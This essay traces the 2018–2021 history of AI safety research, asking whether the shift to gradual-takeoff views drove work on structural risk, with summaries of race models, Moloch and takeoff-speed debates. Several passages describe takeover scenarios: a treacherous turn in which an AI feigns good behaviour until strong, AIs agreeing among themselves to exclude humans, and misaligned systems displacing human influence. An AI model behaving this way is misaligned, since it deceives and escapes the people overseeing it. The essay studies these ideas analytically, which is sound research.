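# Did Work on Structural AI Risk Follow the Turn to Gradual Takeoff? The Record from 2018 to 2021, Before and After

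## The claim and how dates can test it

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from a small influence on the world to a dominant one, a definition close to Daniel Kokotajlo's for the research group AI Impacts. People who work on AI safety, the study of how to keep advanced AI from causing great harm, have long disagreed about how takeoff would unfold. Much of the early writing took seriously the idea that one AI system would quickly leap far ahead of everything else. Around 2018, several researchers argued that AI would instead transform the world gradually and through many actors. Over the next three years, more work appeared on *structural risk*, which comes from the incentives and environment actors face and would remain if any one actor behaved differently.

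A natural explanation for these two developments is that belief in a fast takeoff by one project led researchers to treat safety as the problem of making one AI system do what its operator wants (a *single-system focus*), and that attention to structural risk rose once that belief weakened. This *takeoff explanation* is a causal claim about the history of a research field, so the record can support or undermine it by showing which works came first, what reasons their authors gave, and who changed their mind about what.

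### Why a single winner would make other systems irrelevant

Suppose that one project builds a system which, within weeks, becomes more capable than the rest of the world combined. Rival firms, governments and weaker AI systems could no longer change the outcome. The future would depend on that system's aims, so a researcher with limited time should study how to give it the right ones. Suppose instead that many systems of similar ability develop together under different owners. Each might do exactly what its owner wants, and the result could still be bad for everyone, because the owners compete and any owner who is careful loses ground. A researcher who expects many comparable systems therefore has much more reason to study how they interact than one who expects a single runaway system.

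Much of the vocabulary comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a post for an online reading group, summarises the book's chapter on whether one project could come to dictate the future. Bostrom's term *decisive strategic advantage* means "a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination". A project with that advantage could form a *singleton*, a single global agency strong enough to solve all major coordination problems. This idea considerably strengthens the takeoff explanation, because if the winner can solve these problems, ruinous competition matters only until somebody wins, and the lasting question is whether the winner has good aims.

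In *A shift in arguments for AI risk* (2019), written at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Tom Adamczewski argued that much of Bostrom's case depends on the assumption of a sudden jump in capability. Without a jump, a single system would find it hard to get far enough ahead to take control. People could also use trial and error to fix misaligned systems, whose goals differ from what their makers intended. A "treacherous turn", in which a system behaves well while weak and turns on its makers once strong, also becomes less likely, since weaker systems would presumably attempt one earlier and fail.

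Someone can drop the assumption of a jump without turning to structural risk. Adamczewski notes that Grace and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano dropped it and still saw misaligned AI as the source of danger. They thought such systems could spread through the economy until human values faded from prominence. A commenter on the essay pointed out that a decisive strategic advantage depends on the gap between the most capable AI and its nearest rival, while a gradual loss of human influence depends on the gap between AIs and humans. The second gap can widen even if no AI leads the others, and aligning each system is still an obvious remedy.

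Competition also matters in a fast takeoff. *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares superintelligence with nuclear weapons. A state that expects to get superintelligence first has a strong incentive to use its lead, and a state that expects to come second may try something desperate beforehand. Another commenter on Adamczewski's essay argued that worries about arms races seem to belong to the newer literature, yet presuppose that people expect sudden growth to reward whoever moves first. Since structural concern is logically compatible with either view of takeoff, the takeoff explanation is most plausible as a claim about where researchers' attention went.

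### Speed, continuity and locality

People who say "fast takeoff" often run together how long takeoff lasts, whether progress jumps, and whether one project pulls away from the rest.

Bostrom's categories concern calendar time. In his scheme, as the reading group's notes in *Superintelligence 6* (2014) give it, the clock starts at human-level machine intelligence and stops at superintelligence. A fast takeoff takes minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. He models the speed as a ratio:

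rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is the difficulty of improving it. Bostrom expected effort to rise once AI reached human level, at first because success would attract money and people, and later because the system would do most of the work of improving itself (he calls the start of this stage the *crossover*). If the difficulty stayed level or fell, the system's improvement would then speed up sharply. He concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff was likely, though he could not exclude a slow one.

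Grace doubted that a project would reach the crossover so easily. She used Google as an example. If it made searching 10% faster and its staff spent about 0.5% of their working hours on searches, they would save 0.05% of their time, and the next improvement would come 1.0005 times as fast as the last. Feedback that weak would take a long time to matter. To pull ahead of the rest of the world, a project would have to supply most of its own inputs, and few organisations come close to doing that.

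Continuity concerns the shape of progress. A *discontinuous* takeoff contains a sudden jump far above the earlier trend in capability or impact. In a *gradual* takeoff, slightly weaker AI has already changed the world greatly before the strongest AI arrives. Many researchers call the gradual kind "slow", following Christiano, who defined the term by the order in which slower and faster doublings of world output occur. The word misleads people, as Raemon (2024) complained in *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*. A gradual takeoff may well take less calendar time than a discontinuous one, because useful AI would speed up AI research from early on. In a discontinuous takeoff, developers make little use of AI in their own work until near the end.

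Christiano had written that slow takeoff seems to mean that AI has a larger impact on the world, sooner. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2021), his main opponent on the question, called this phrasing disingenuous because people with slow-takeoff views may expect the impact earlier relative to superintelligence, but they usually expect it at a later calendar date. The term "slow takeoff" is also ambiguous. It could mean a takeoff lasting decades, as in Bostrom's scheme, or a few years of very steep but unbroken growth, which Bostrom's scheme classes as moderate.

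In a *local* takeoff, one project or system pulls far ahead of the rest of the world. Locality differs from polarity, which describes the outcome. *The Polarity Problem* defines a *unipolar* outcome as one in which a single superintelligence shapes the future, and a *multipolar* outcome as one in which several do so through cooperation or conflict. Many writers use both words more broadly, for worlds with one or several dominant actors of any kind. A takeoff that many projects share could still end with one dominant power, through conquest, merger or treaty.

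Locality is separate from continuity, because one project can get far ahead of another even if progress is smooth. According to Grace's notes, front-running projects have historically led by a few months to a few years. Suppose two projects follow the same smooth growth curve, six months apart. The leader is about 1.2 times as capable as the follower if capability doubles every two years, and 64 times as capable if it doubles every month. This is roughly Bostrom's reason for thinking that a second project could begin its takeoff before the first had finished and still end up far behind.

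The reverse case is possible too. Grace pointed out that all the copies of an AI program might together be far more capable than the rest of humanity without anyone gaining a decisive strategic advantage, because different parties controlled different copies. She thought this was the usual outcome for new technology. The takeoff explanation therefore mostly requires a change of mind about locality, because an author who came to accept continuous progress might still have believed that one project would win.

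*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, also on Astral Codex Ten, argues that gradual progress would leave time to test AI slightly below human level and to bring governments on board. But it would also go through the usual channels, so it would be as muddled and hard to control as most things that do. If the idea of gradual takeoff did turn researchers towards structural risk, this muddle is the most likely reason.

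### Four accounts of the same record

The takeoff explanation has three serious alternatives, and the four accounts make different predictions. Some outside change, such as visible progress in machine learning or the growth of the AI industry, might have changed both people's views of takeoff and their choice of topics. The two lines of work might have developed independently. Or the causation might run the other way, with people who already thought in terms of markets, competition and the spread of technology finding gradual takeoff easier to believe.

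| Account | Order of works | Reasons authors give | Who changes | If fast-takeoff views return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeoff views changed the research | Arguments for gradual takeoff, then structural work | Gradual or multipolar takeoff makes interactions matter | The same people, first in view and then in topic | Structural work declines |
| A common cause changed both | Both rise after the outside event, in either order | The outside event itself | Many people change both at about the same time | Structural work lasts as long as its cause does |
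| Independent growth | No steady order | Structural authors cite other fields and seldom mention takeoff | Mostly different people | Little effect |
| Structural thinking came first | Structural work, then arguments for gradual takeoff | Competition and diffusion make a runaway leader unlikely | People with structural views adopt gradual takeoff | Structural work continues, and its authors resist the return |

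Stated reasons are better evidence here than chronological order, and some writers do reason the way the takeoff explanation requires. *Utopia in the Fog* disputes that a single superintelligence should be the default expectation, and calls for more work on problems other than value alignment and control. *Nice-ish smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades* argues that a smooth takeoff leads to a world with no dominant authority, where competition among copied and modified digital minds determines what survives. *Continuity Assumptions* describes differences over continuity as "upstream" of many disagreements about AI safety. However, that claim is about how beliefs are related, and it would hold even if nobody had ever changed topic because of such a belief.

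Other authors give reasons that fit the takeoff explanation less well. In *AI Governance* (2020), an essay that the Future of Humanity Institute also published, the political scientist Allan Dafoe treats superintelligence as one perspective among several. He argues that the superintelligence perspective identifies a sufficient condition for existential catastrophe, but not a necessary one. He also describes an "ecology" perspective, with many diverse systems, and one that treats AI as a general-purpose technology. Someone could accept all of this and still think a fast takeoff quite likely. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, puts the largest share of his probability of existential failure on problems other than individual misaligned systems, and he borrows the term "structural risk" for them. He argues from the need for AI systems that are compatible with society and assumes nothing about how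 quickly AI will advance.

It is harder to tell who changed, because a field can shift without anyone in it changing their mind. A commenter on Adamczewski's essay observed that some people in 2010 surely already thought the main danger was bad people using AI, and that by 2019 more of them counted as members of the community. If newcomers wrote most of the structural work, the takeoff explanation is much weaker, even if every date falls in the right order. Some people clearly did change their minds. In *What are the top priorities in a slow-takeoff, multipolar world?* (2021), JP Addison reported having believed for years in "fast-takeoff and therefore a unipolar world" and being now at least half persuaded of the alternative. Along with this change, Addison had become much more worried about races to the bottom. The post asks what others should work on, so it is evidence of a change in Addison's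 concerns but not yet of a change in research.

Doubt about sudden takeoff might also have shrunk the field. In *Foom Justifies AI Risk Efforts Now*, the economist Robin Hanson (2017) argued that "foom", a sudden explosion in one AI's abilities, was still the main reason for society to be concerned about AI risk. On that view, people who stopped believing in foom should have left for other causes. A reply, *Some disjunctive reasons for urgency on AI risk*, named Christiano as someone who doubted foom but still thought alignment work urgent. Christiano kept both his field and his topic, so his case supports neither Hanson's view nor the takeoff explanation.

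A return of fast-takeoff views would be the closest thing to an experiment, because it would reverse the supposed cause. Work on arms races could grow even if the takeoff explanation is right, since belief in a decisive advantage gives states a reason to race. Only a decline in work on slower and more diffuse harms would clearly support the explanation.

### Limits of dating

Publication dates lag behind the work itself by uneven amounts. Adamczewski wrote his essay in February 2019 and later released it unrevised because he was starting a new job. He credited many of its ideas to Ben Garfinkel, and one reader guessed that it had already been discussed a good deal in private. The reply to Hanson sat in a drafts folder from August 2017 until a later Hanson essay reminded its author of it. The delay can be much longer for academic work. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe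 and Flynn, 2020) appeared in an Oxford University Press book, but its first version dates from 2016 and its version 4.3 from 2018. A count by year of publication would place it after the turn to gradual takeoff, although its first version came two years before the turn.

Beliefs can be older still. Christiano contributed a dissent to Grace's reading-group post in October 2014, arguing that small groups with a new technology normally sell or lease it to others, and that larger groups overtake them. A team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world, which he thought conceivable but unlikely. So he already doubted a local takeoff before 2018, though many other people may have begun to doubt it that year.

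Better dates still would not show whether the turn to gradual takeoff led to the structural work. Progress in machine learning could have prompted both, leading bloggers to write about gradual takeoff and academics to write about competition between states and firms. Because blog posts appear within weeks and academic papers take years, the takeoff arguments would come out first even if they had no influence on the structural work.

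## Races, markets and worlds of many AIs before 2018

Several early authors studied competition even though they expected a single winner. This counts against the idea that belief in a fast, local takeoff kept researchers from thinking about competition among many AI systems. If it had, little such thinking should exist from before 2018, and most of it should come from people who doubted that kind of takeoff. Robin Hanson, who doubted it from the start, fits that pattern well.

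### One project against a whole economy

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their blog posts from late 2008 on whether one AI could improve itself quickly enough to take over the world. Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, which owns tools that are good for making better tools and keeps nearly all its improvements to itself. Each round of improvement makes its toolmakers more productive, until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that such a plan had even a tiny chance of working.

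The closest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, a computer pioneer who in 1962 proposed using computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools. In 1968 his team showed about a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart had a skilled team and the right idea long before almost anyone else, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson concluded that most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users, so a project that works in secret misses most of them.

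Hanson also listed the factors that decide how far the best competitor gets ahead of the rest. The gap widens if earlier wins help a competitor win again, or if quality depends on a few crucial choices. It narrows if firms need each other's inputs, share technical standards or learn each other's secrets. He noted that our form of life seems to have eliminated every rival form on Earth, while farming and industry spread more evenly, mainly because information leaked more easily by then. Yudkowsky accepted these factors and added "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own improvement. He thought recursivity helped explain why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart had not. So the two men largely agreed about what makes a takeoff local but disagreed about how strongly each factor would apply to AI.

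Hanson accepted that growth could be very fast but denied that one project would capture it. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes him as expecting gradual change, like the Agricultural or Industrial Revolutions. But in the debate he guessed that the economy, which now doubles about every sixteen years, would come to double in somewhere between a week and a month. An economy that doubles monthly grows about 4,000-fold in a year.

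The debate also covered races. Hanson warned that any big technology can turn into what he called a total tech war, in which each side refuses to share or trade because it expects the other to do the same. Such a war, he wrote, exists exactly when a substantial group believes that it does, so careless talk about one could start it. Yudkowsky replied that this depends on the technology, and distinguished three cases:

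- Progress is smooth enough that nobody pulls far ahead, even if nobody shares.
- Progress is steep enough that a leader who does not share will come to dominate, but sharing prevents this.
- Progress contains cliffs, so that one participant gets the option of taking over even after everyone has tried to share.

A belief in total war can be self-fulfilling only in the second case. Yudkowsky thought nanotechnology probably belonged in that case and AI in the third.

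He had also thought about what would happen if nobody won, and he called that future "obviously abhorrent". Many agents, each able to attack the others, would spend enormous resources on defence and race to seize the resources of space. Most would degenerate into creatures that did little except seize more. He took much of this picture from Hanson's own papers. If no AI could improve fast enough to take over, his fallback was for uploads (people whose minds run as software) to set up a constitution enforced by their computers and controlled by majority vote. So in 2008 the best-known advocate of a fast, local takeoff already had a structural argument, which made him keener on a single, benevolent winner.

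Hanson was much less worried, because he trusted institutions. Yudkowsky thought that AIs without humane values could trivially agree to exclude slow, defenceless humans from the system. Hanson answered that large-scale coordination depends on institutions, and that AIs would need the same institutions to keep the peace among themselves. He thought it would be far from easy to exterminate one class of owners while keeping everyone else's property safe. The disagreement matters because a world of many AIs might be quite good for humans if AIs cannot separate human property rights from their own, and terrible if they can.

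Yudkowsky returned to locality in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, a 2013 technical report. According to its table of contents, the section on local versus distributed intelligence explosions takes up about six of roughly ninety pages. He had noticed the possibility of many AIs, but gave it a small share of his attention.

### A race that somebody wins

The first mathematical model of an AI race in this literature came from people close to Yudkowsky's side of the debate. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modeled how much safety competing teams would give up to build the first AI. Carl Shulman, who had written guest posts for the 2008 debate, was then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky also worked. The journal version appeared in *AI and Society* in 2016.

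The model has *n* teams. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely. It chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, where *s* is the winning team's safety level alone.

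Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team with *e* = 0 does not care who wins, while one with *e* = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The parameter µ sets how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. Dropping every precaution adds 1 to a team's score, which matters a lot if capabilities run from 0 to 1 and very little if they run from 0 to 100.

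The authors then looked for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. The simplest case is one in which no team knows any capability, including its own. They thought this close to the real situation, because people know what resources they have but not how hard AI is to build. Suppose a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by about ε/µ. Each extra win is worth *s* × *e* to it, the difference between succeeding itself and watching an equally careful rival succeed. Against this, the team would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, and those wins are now riskier, which costs it ε/*n*. Gain and cost balance at

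s = µ / (en)

and if this comes to more than 1, every team chooses complete safety. Precautions therefore fall as the number of teams or the enmity between them rises, and they increase with the importance of skill.

Teams choose different levels of safety if they know more. A team that knows only its own capability *x* chooses *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), up to a maximum of 1, so less capable teams take more risk. If every team knows all the teams' capabilities, the leader chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, again up to 1, where Δ is its lead over the second team. It chooses that level because the second team would not gain enough from extra risk to make catching up worthwhile.

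For two teams and µ = 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Halving the enmity removes the danger completely if the teams are ignorant, but leaves a large risk if they are informed. This result surprised Armstrong and colleagues. Ignorant teams all settle on the same moderate level of caution, whereas a team that learns it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to gamble. Extra teams usually make things worse. With five teams at full enmity, the risk is 80% under ignorance and 83% in both informed cases. The exception is when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams gamble then, and a weak team is less likely to win against a larger field.

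The most capable team wins in all three equilibria, so giving up safety does not change who wins. If the teams could all bind themselves to complete safety, the same team would win, nobody would be worse off and the risk of disaster would disappear. No team can bring this about alone, and one that refuses to cut corners mainly makes it more likely that a less careful team finishes first. This is structural risk in the strict sense, described five years before Allan Dafoe's 2018 research agenda for AI governance. The authors also suggested structural remedies, including merging projects, building trust and agreeing on common aims.

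Yet the authors assumed that the first AI would be "very powerful and transformative", and the danger depends heavily on that assumption. The model includes no reward for finishing second. If the runner-up could sell a similar system a few months later, a team would have much less reason to risk a disaster in order to finish first. The model would also leave out much of the danger in a world of many comparable AIs, where the losing teams' carelessness would matter too. It does not include takeoff speed, but it suits a world in which one project wins outright, which is roughly what people who believed in a fast, local takeoff expected.

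### One chapter on many AIs, and a hope for one gardener

Bostrom covered both concerns in *Superintelligence* the following year, but gave them very unequal space. In one of its fifteen chapters, on multipolar outcomes, he considers what happens if digital minds become common and no one gains a decisive strategic advantage. Because people can copy such minds cheaply, wages fall towards the cost of running one. Bostrom compares humans who have only their labour to sell to horses after the arrival of the car. People who own capital may become extremely rich. But the digital population can grow very quickly, which may push most of its members to bare subsistence, and competition may favour minds that enjoy nothing or are not conscious. Bostrom also thought a multipolar world might not last, since a later technological leap or a treaty could still produce a singleton.

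Most of the rest of the book covers how a single superintelligence might gain power, what it would want, how its makers could control it and which values they should give it. A chapter on strategy returns to races between projects, using the model Bostrom had built with Armstrong and Shulman. This balance of topics is good evidence for the takeoff explanation if that explanation is about which topics got attention. Bostrom understood competition well enough to model it, but he thought one project was likely to win and wrote mostly about that project's AI.

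Later that July, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander gave the structural problem its most famous statement in *Meditations on Moloch* (Alexander, 2014). He used the name of Moloch, an ancient god of child sacrifice, for a process he called a *multipolar trap*. Competitors who all want more of one thing get a chance to gain it by sacrificing something else they value. Those who take the chance prosper, and the others die out or copy them. In the end, everyone's relative position is about the same as before, but the sacrificed value is gone.

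One of Alexander's examples is an island of rats that spend their spare time making art. When the island fills up and food runs short, a few rats give up art to look for more food, and slightly fewer of their young die. After enough generations, no rat makes art, although no rat ever wanted to abolish it. A trap can also persist when it gives no one a competitive advantage. Alexander imagines a country in which everyone must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day, and must join in killing anyone who disobeys or fails to enforce the rule. Every citizen hates these rules, but none can safely be the first to stop following them.

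Alexander then asked why life is not already much worse, and gave four reasons. Resources are sometimes plentiful. Physical limits make some cruelties unprofitable, since a starved worker produces little. Firms and politicians often win by giving people what they want. And people coordinate through governments, customs and other institutions. He expected technology to weaken the first three. A coffee plantation has to treat its workers tolerably while it needs them, but that pressure ends once a robot can pick coffee more cheaply. He thought coordination might improve, but probably not enough.

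Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a reply on another blog, objects that Alexander seems to assume completely selfish behaviour, and that niceness would win if he assumed 95% selfishness instead. This is a fair objection to his milder cases, such as scientists who keep using poor methods because their journals reward striking results. It is less persuasive about the rats, because selection works against those that hold back out of kindness. They leave fewer descendants, however many of them there are at first.

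Alexander's hope matters more to the takeoff explanation than his diagnosis. He thought the only lasting escape was to put a "Gardener" over the whole universe, one agent that works for human values and is strong enough to suppress all competition. He believed this was possible because self-improvement would be so fast that one AI might get far ahead of everyone else. If several did so at once, he wrote, "we would be super-doomed". Alexander was as worried about structural risk as anyone who wrote on it later, but fast, local takeoff gave him hope because it turned a problem about everybody's incentives into the problem of giving one machine the right values.

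### Economies that no longer need people

Hanson worked out the other future in detail in *The Age of Em* (2016), which describes a society of *ems*, software copies of particular human brains. In 2008 he had explained how such a society might arrive gradually. If scientists learn to scan and model brains well before computers are cheap enough to run the models, ems replace human workers as computing costs fall. But if the last breakthrough comes when running an em already costs far less than a human wage, the group that makes it could gain enormous wealth. So even Hanson's view left room for a local takeoff.

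Shulman had raised a difficulty for the peaceful version of Hanson's world. Humans keep their wealth there only if ems are obedient enough to respect it, but a government or ideological movement could use equally obedient ems to disarm its rivals and create a singleton.

In the book, most humans are comfortably retired, live far from the ems, and support themselves with investments in the ems' economy. A critique on the economics website Econlib (2016) quoted Hanson's account of these humans and called his definition of "marginalized" bizarre. Whether such a future is a catastrophe depends largely on how long the humans' property claims last, a question Hanson and Yudkowsky had been unable to settle in 2008.

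Alexander reviewed the book on his blog, Slate Star Codex, in May 2016 (*Book Review*), and soon published a sequel, *Ascended Economy?*, that removed the human-like minds. It begins with a company that makes batteries for electric cars. The inventor wants to improve the world, the workers want to support their families, the chief executive wants a yacht, and the customers want to drive their children to football practice. The company replaces the inventor with an algorithm, then the workers with robots, then the chief executive with a program that runs businesses better. Each step makes sense for a profit-seeking firm. An automated fund buys the shares, and the batteries now go into lorries that carry raw materials for other automated firms. The economy could grow as fast as ever, mining, building and perhaps spreading into space, with almost no connection to anything a person wants.

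Alexander considered the objection that firms exist because somebody wants what they make. The first companies sell to humans, the next ones sell to those companies, and so on, so human wishes ought to govern the whole chain. He gave two ways this could fail. Two firms might accidentally form a closed loop, with one buying steel to make mining robots and the other buying mining robots to produce steel. Or each layer of companies might serve the one below it slightly badly, so that after a hundred layers the result had little to do with what people wanted. He said he did not know whether a loop could grow to the size of an economy. A commenter added that billions of human consumers have a lot of economic influence, and that the process can move only as fast as people put AIs in charge.

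His worry about regulation is better supported. Companies already look for loopholes in the rules that limit their profits. Automated companies would look harder, would have only the scruples programmed into them, and might run on computers in many countries at once. Controlling them would then require solving the alignment problem. This case involves both the structural and the single-system problem, since competition produces the automated firms and misaligned goals make them dangerous.

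Alexander did not expect any of this to happen, because he thought superintelligence would probably "explode while still in the lab", before anyone could build an economy around it. The ascended economy was his account of what would follow from Hanson's assumptions of fast growth and no early intelligence explosion, but without the ems. He had therefore described structural failure under a gradual takeoff in detail while expecting a sudden one, and that expectation gave him little reason to keep working on the scenario.

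### Programs that read each other's code

Technical researchers had also begun to study how AI systems might deal with one another. In 2008 Yudkowsky had mentioned binding agreements, enforced by examining source code, as a possible patch for a dangerous race. Five years later he and Christiano, who would go on to disagree sharply about takeoff, were in a group that worked out a simple case. Their paper, *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, concerns a game in which each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. In the paper's version, the players are programs that can read each other's code.

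A program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself would defect against one whose code differs trivially. The group instead studied a program called FairBot, which searches for a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each one's decision depends on a proof about the other's. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, which states that if a formal system can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true", it can also prove P. Let P be the claim that both FairBots cooperate. If P had a proof, both programs would find it and cooperate, which would make P true. The system can prove this, so by the theorem it can also prove P, and the two programs find that proof and cooperate.

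The argument assumed that the programs had unlimited time to search for proofs. In 2016 Critch dropped this assumption by proving a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. Programs that stop searching at a fixed length can still cooperate if the limit is large enough, even if their code differs. Critch, who in 2021 listed forerunners of his work on multi-agent failure, was therefore already studying interactions between AI systems before the turn to gradual takeoff.

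The results rest on strong assumptions. Each program must see the code that the other actually runs, which rival developers would have good reason to hide. Machines that can make binding commitments to each other could avoid a ruinous race, but they could also make the kind of agreement that Yudkowsky had feared, one that leaves out humans, who have no source code to show. The mathematics does not depend on how quickly AI improves, and people with opposite views of takeoff worked on it together.

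The takeoff explanation therefore cannot be that belief in a fast, local takeoff prevented structural analysis. A race model can assume that the winner takes everything, and that prize makes its teams reckless. Hanson's case fits the reverse account better, since he concluded from how tools and markets work that a runaway leader was unlikely. A weaker form of the takeoff explanation is still plausible. For Yudkowsky in 2008 and Alexander in 2014, a single well-designed winner would end races and traps, so aligning one system would also solve the structural problem. Anyone who stopped expecting such a winner would need another solution.

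## The case for gradual takeoff, 2015 to 2020

Two essays published in February 2018 gave reasons not to expect a sudden takeoff. Katja Grace's appeared on the AI Impacts website on 23 February, and Paul Christiano's *Takeoff Speeds* appeared on his blog the next day. The essays made these arguments easy to find and cite, though both writers had held similar views for some time. Christiano had doubted a local takeoff since at least 2014, and AI Impacts had been collecting historical cases of sudden progress since 2015.

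### A worse version comes first

Christiano mainly argued that a somewhat weaker AI will probably exist before an extremely powerful one, because people usually manage to build a worse version of something before a good one, and that the weaker AI would have almost as large an effect on economic growth and military power. If both claims hold, AI will already have transformed the world by the time the most powerful systems arrive. Christiano thought technology had a great track record of developing this way, and he named nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

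Christiano believed that he and his opponents mostly disagreed about the period before powerful AI. As he understood them, they imagined that the world would look roughly as it did in 2018 until somebody was about to gain a decisive strategic advantage. He expected upheaval well before that point, so any strategy for handling powerful AI would have to work during that upheaval.

To turn this into a prediction, he proposed a test based on world output, the total value of what all economies produce. Takeoff is slow, in his sense, if there is a complete four-year interval in which world output doubles before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. He also expected a doubling over eight years before the first doubling over two. If output doubles in *T* years at a steady rate, annual growth is

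g = 2^(1/T) − 1

which gives these rates:

| Time for world output to double | Annual growth |
|---|---|
| about 23 years | 3% (roughly the recent rate) |
| 8 years | 9.1% |
| 4 years | 18.9% |
| 2 years | 41.4% |
| 1 year | 100% |

If growth stays at 3% and then leaps to 100%, output grows by less than 13% over the four years before the leap, so the takeoff is fast. Now suppose growth rises from 3% to 6%, 12%, 24% and 48% in successive years and then reaches 100%. Output grows by a factor of about 2.2 over the four years from 6% to 48%, so this takeoff counts as slow, even though only five years separate ordinary growth from an economy that doubles annually. Christiano thought AI able to raise growth to about 50% would probably precede AI able to raise it to 100% by years, rather than months or decades.

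Christiano was less sure of gradual takeoff than his reputation suggests. He still gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

Kokotajlo later pointed out a weakness in this test, which is that people might lose control of the future before growth speeds up. He gave European colonialism as a comparison, since European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans by 1700, but growth in world output did not accelerate much until around 1850. He preferred to ask what conditions would be like just before the point of no return, such as whether there would be many comparable AI systems and whether people would have noticed the danger. Christiano still expected growth to accelerate first, partly because he thought AI would greatly shorten the time needed to develop and release products. Kokotajlo's objection matters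 here because structural risk depends on how many actors hold power and what pressures they face, which the growth rate does not measure.

### The arguments for a jump

Most of Christiano's essay responds to arguments that AI will be an exception to the usual pattern. He considered the comparison between humans and chimpanzees the best of these arguments. The two species have similar brains, but only humans build power stations and spacecraft. If the gap between a slightly inferior AI and a powerful one is like the gap between chimps and humans, the inferior AI will be of little use, and the next small improvement will have enormous effects.

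Christiano replied that evolution selected chimps for surviving and reproducing, and that a talent for science would have done little for either in the short run. Developers, by contrast, will try to make every AI system as useful as they can, so an AI at a comparable stage of development would look nothing like a chimp. He expected smooth progress on whatever people are trying to improve, but thought progress on everything else could easily be jumpy.

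He also put the reply in terms of probability. Let *p* be the chance that a leap like the one from chimps to humans would occur even if intelligence normally improves smoothly, because evolution was selecting for other things. Observing the leap should then multiply the odds that intelligence inherently improves in jumps by at most 1/*p*. If *p* is 50%, those odds should at most double.

Other arguments for a jump rest on the possibility that AI lacks a "secret sauce", a single insight that is necessary for general intelligence and makes it easy to achieve. Christiano saw few historical precedents for this, and noted that past successes in AI had depended relatively little on key insights. In September 2021, when he and Yudkowsky debated whether such secrets exist, Christiano added that they are less likely in a crowded field, because the more people have searched an area, the more work a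 large improvement will probably take.

A related idea is that AI becomes far more powerful once it is *universal*, meaning that it can go on learning without limit if given enough time. Christiano agreed that there might be such a threshold but thought AI would cross it early, while still weak. If universality is very valuable, he argued, designers will accept higher costs or slower systems to get it. He suspected that people could already build universal systems but did not bother because they would be uselessly slow. A third idea is that understanding tends to "click" because every part of the world is connected to every other. Christiano said he did not yet understand this argument and was unsure whether it had merit.

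Several more arguments concern how people build and release AI:

- **AGI as a side effect.** Artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work, might surprise everyone because nobody was aiming for it. Christiano expected people to see it coming and invest heavily.
- **Deployment.** Companies take years to put today's AI to use, but a very powerful AI could put itself to use almost at once. Christiano expected systems in between to take an intermediate amount of time.
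- **Training and running.** Training a system takes far more computing power than running it, so whoever trains the first powerful AI could immediately run a great many copies. Christiano answered with an argument about investment. If a project can raise some sum to train an AI that could take over the world, somebody could have raised half as much six months earlier to train one that would merely transform it, and would have made enormous profits in the meantime.
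- **Self-improvement.** An AI that is good at improving itself could quickly become much better. But before that, Christiano argued, there will be AI that is mediocre at improving itself.

All of these replies depend on there being a useful middle stage that somebody has a reason to occupy. That is usually true of products in competitive markets, but less obviously true of a process that accelerates itself, because the mediocre stage might last for years or only a few hours. Christiano acknowledged that he did not feel he understood the intuitions behind fast takeoff, and asked its supporters to explain them.

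Yudkowsky answered in late 2021 that weaker AI systems may well come first but have far less than a proportionate impact. A nuclear pile behaves very differently once each neutron produces slightly more than one further neutron rather than slightly less, and he thought the step from chimps to humans showed that intelligence can work the same way. He also expected regulation and bureaucracy to stop weaker AI from doubling the world economy before a system arrived that could bypass them.

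### Eleven reasons to expect an exception

In AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018), Grace started with the base rate, asking how often any technology makes a sudden jump, and then asked whether AGI is special. She measured each jump by how many years of progress at the previous rate would have produced the same improvement.

She thought that jumps of more than about ten years' progress were rare on measures that people naturally care about, and AI Impacts had so far verified around five. This count left out measures that start from zero. For example, when a company sells its first scooter, the number of its scooters goes from zero to one, which is infinitely faster than earlier progress but uninteresting.

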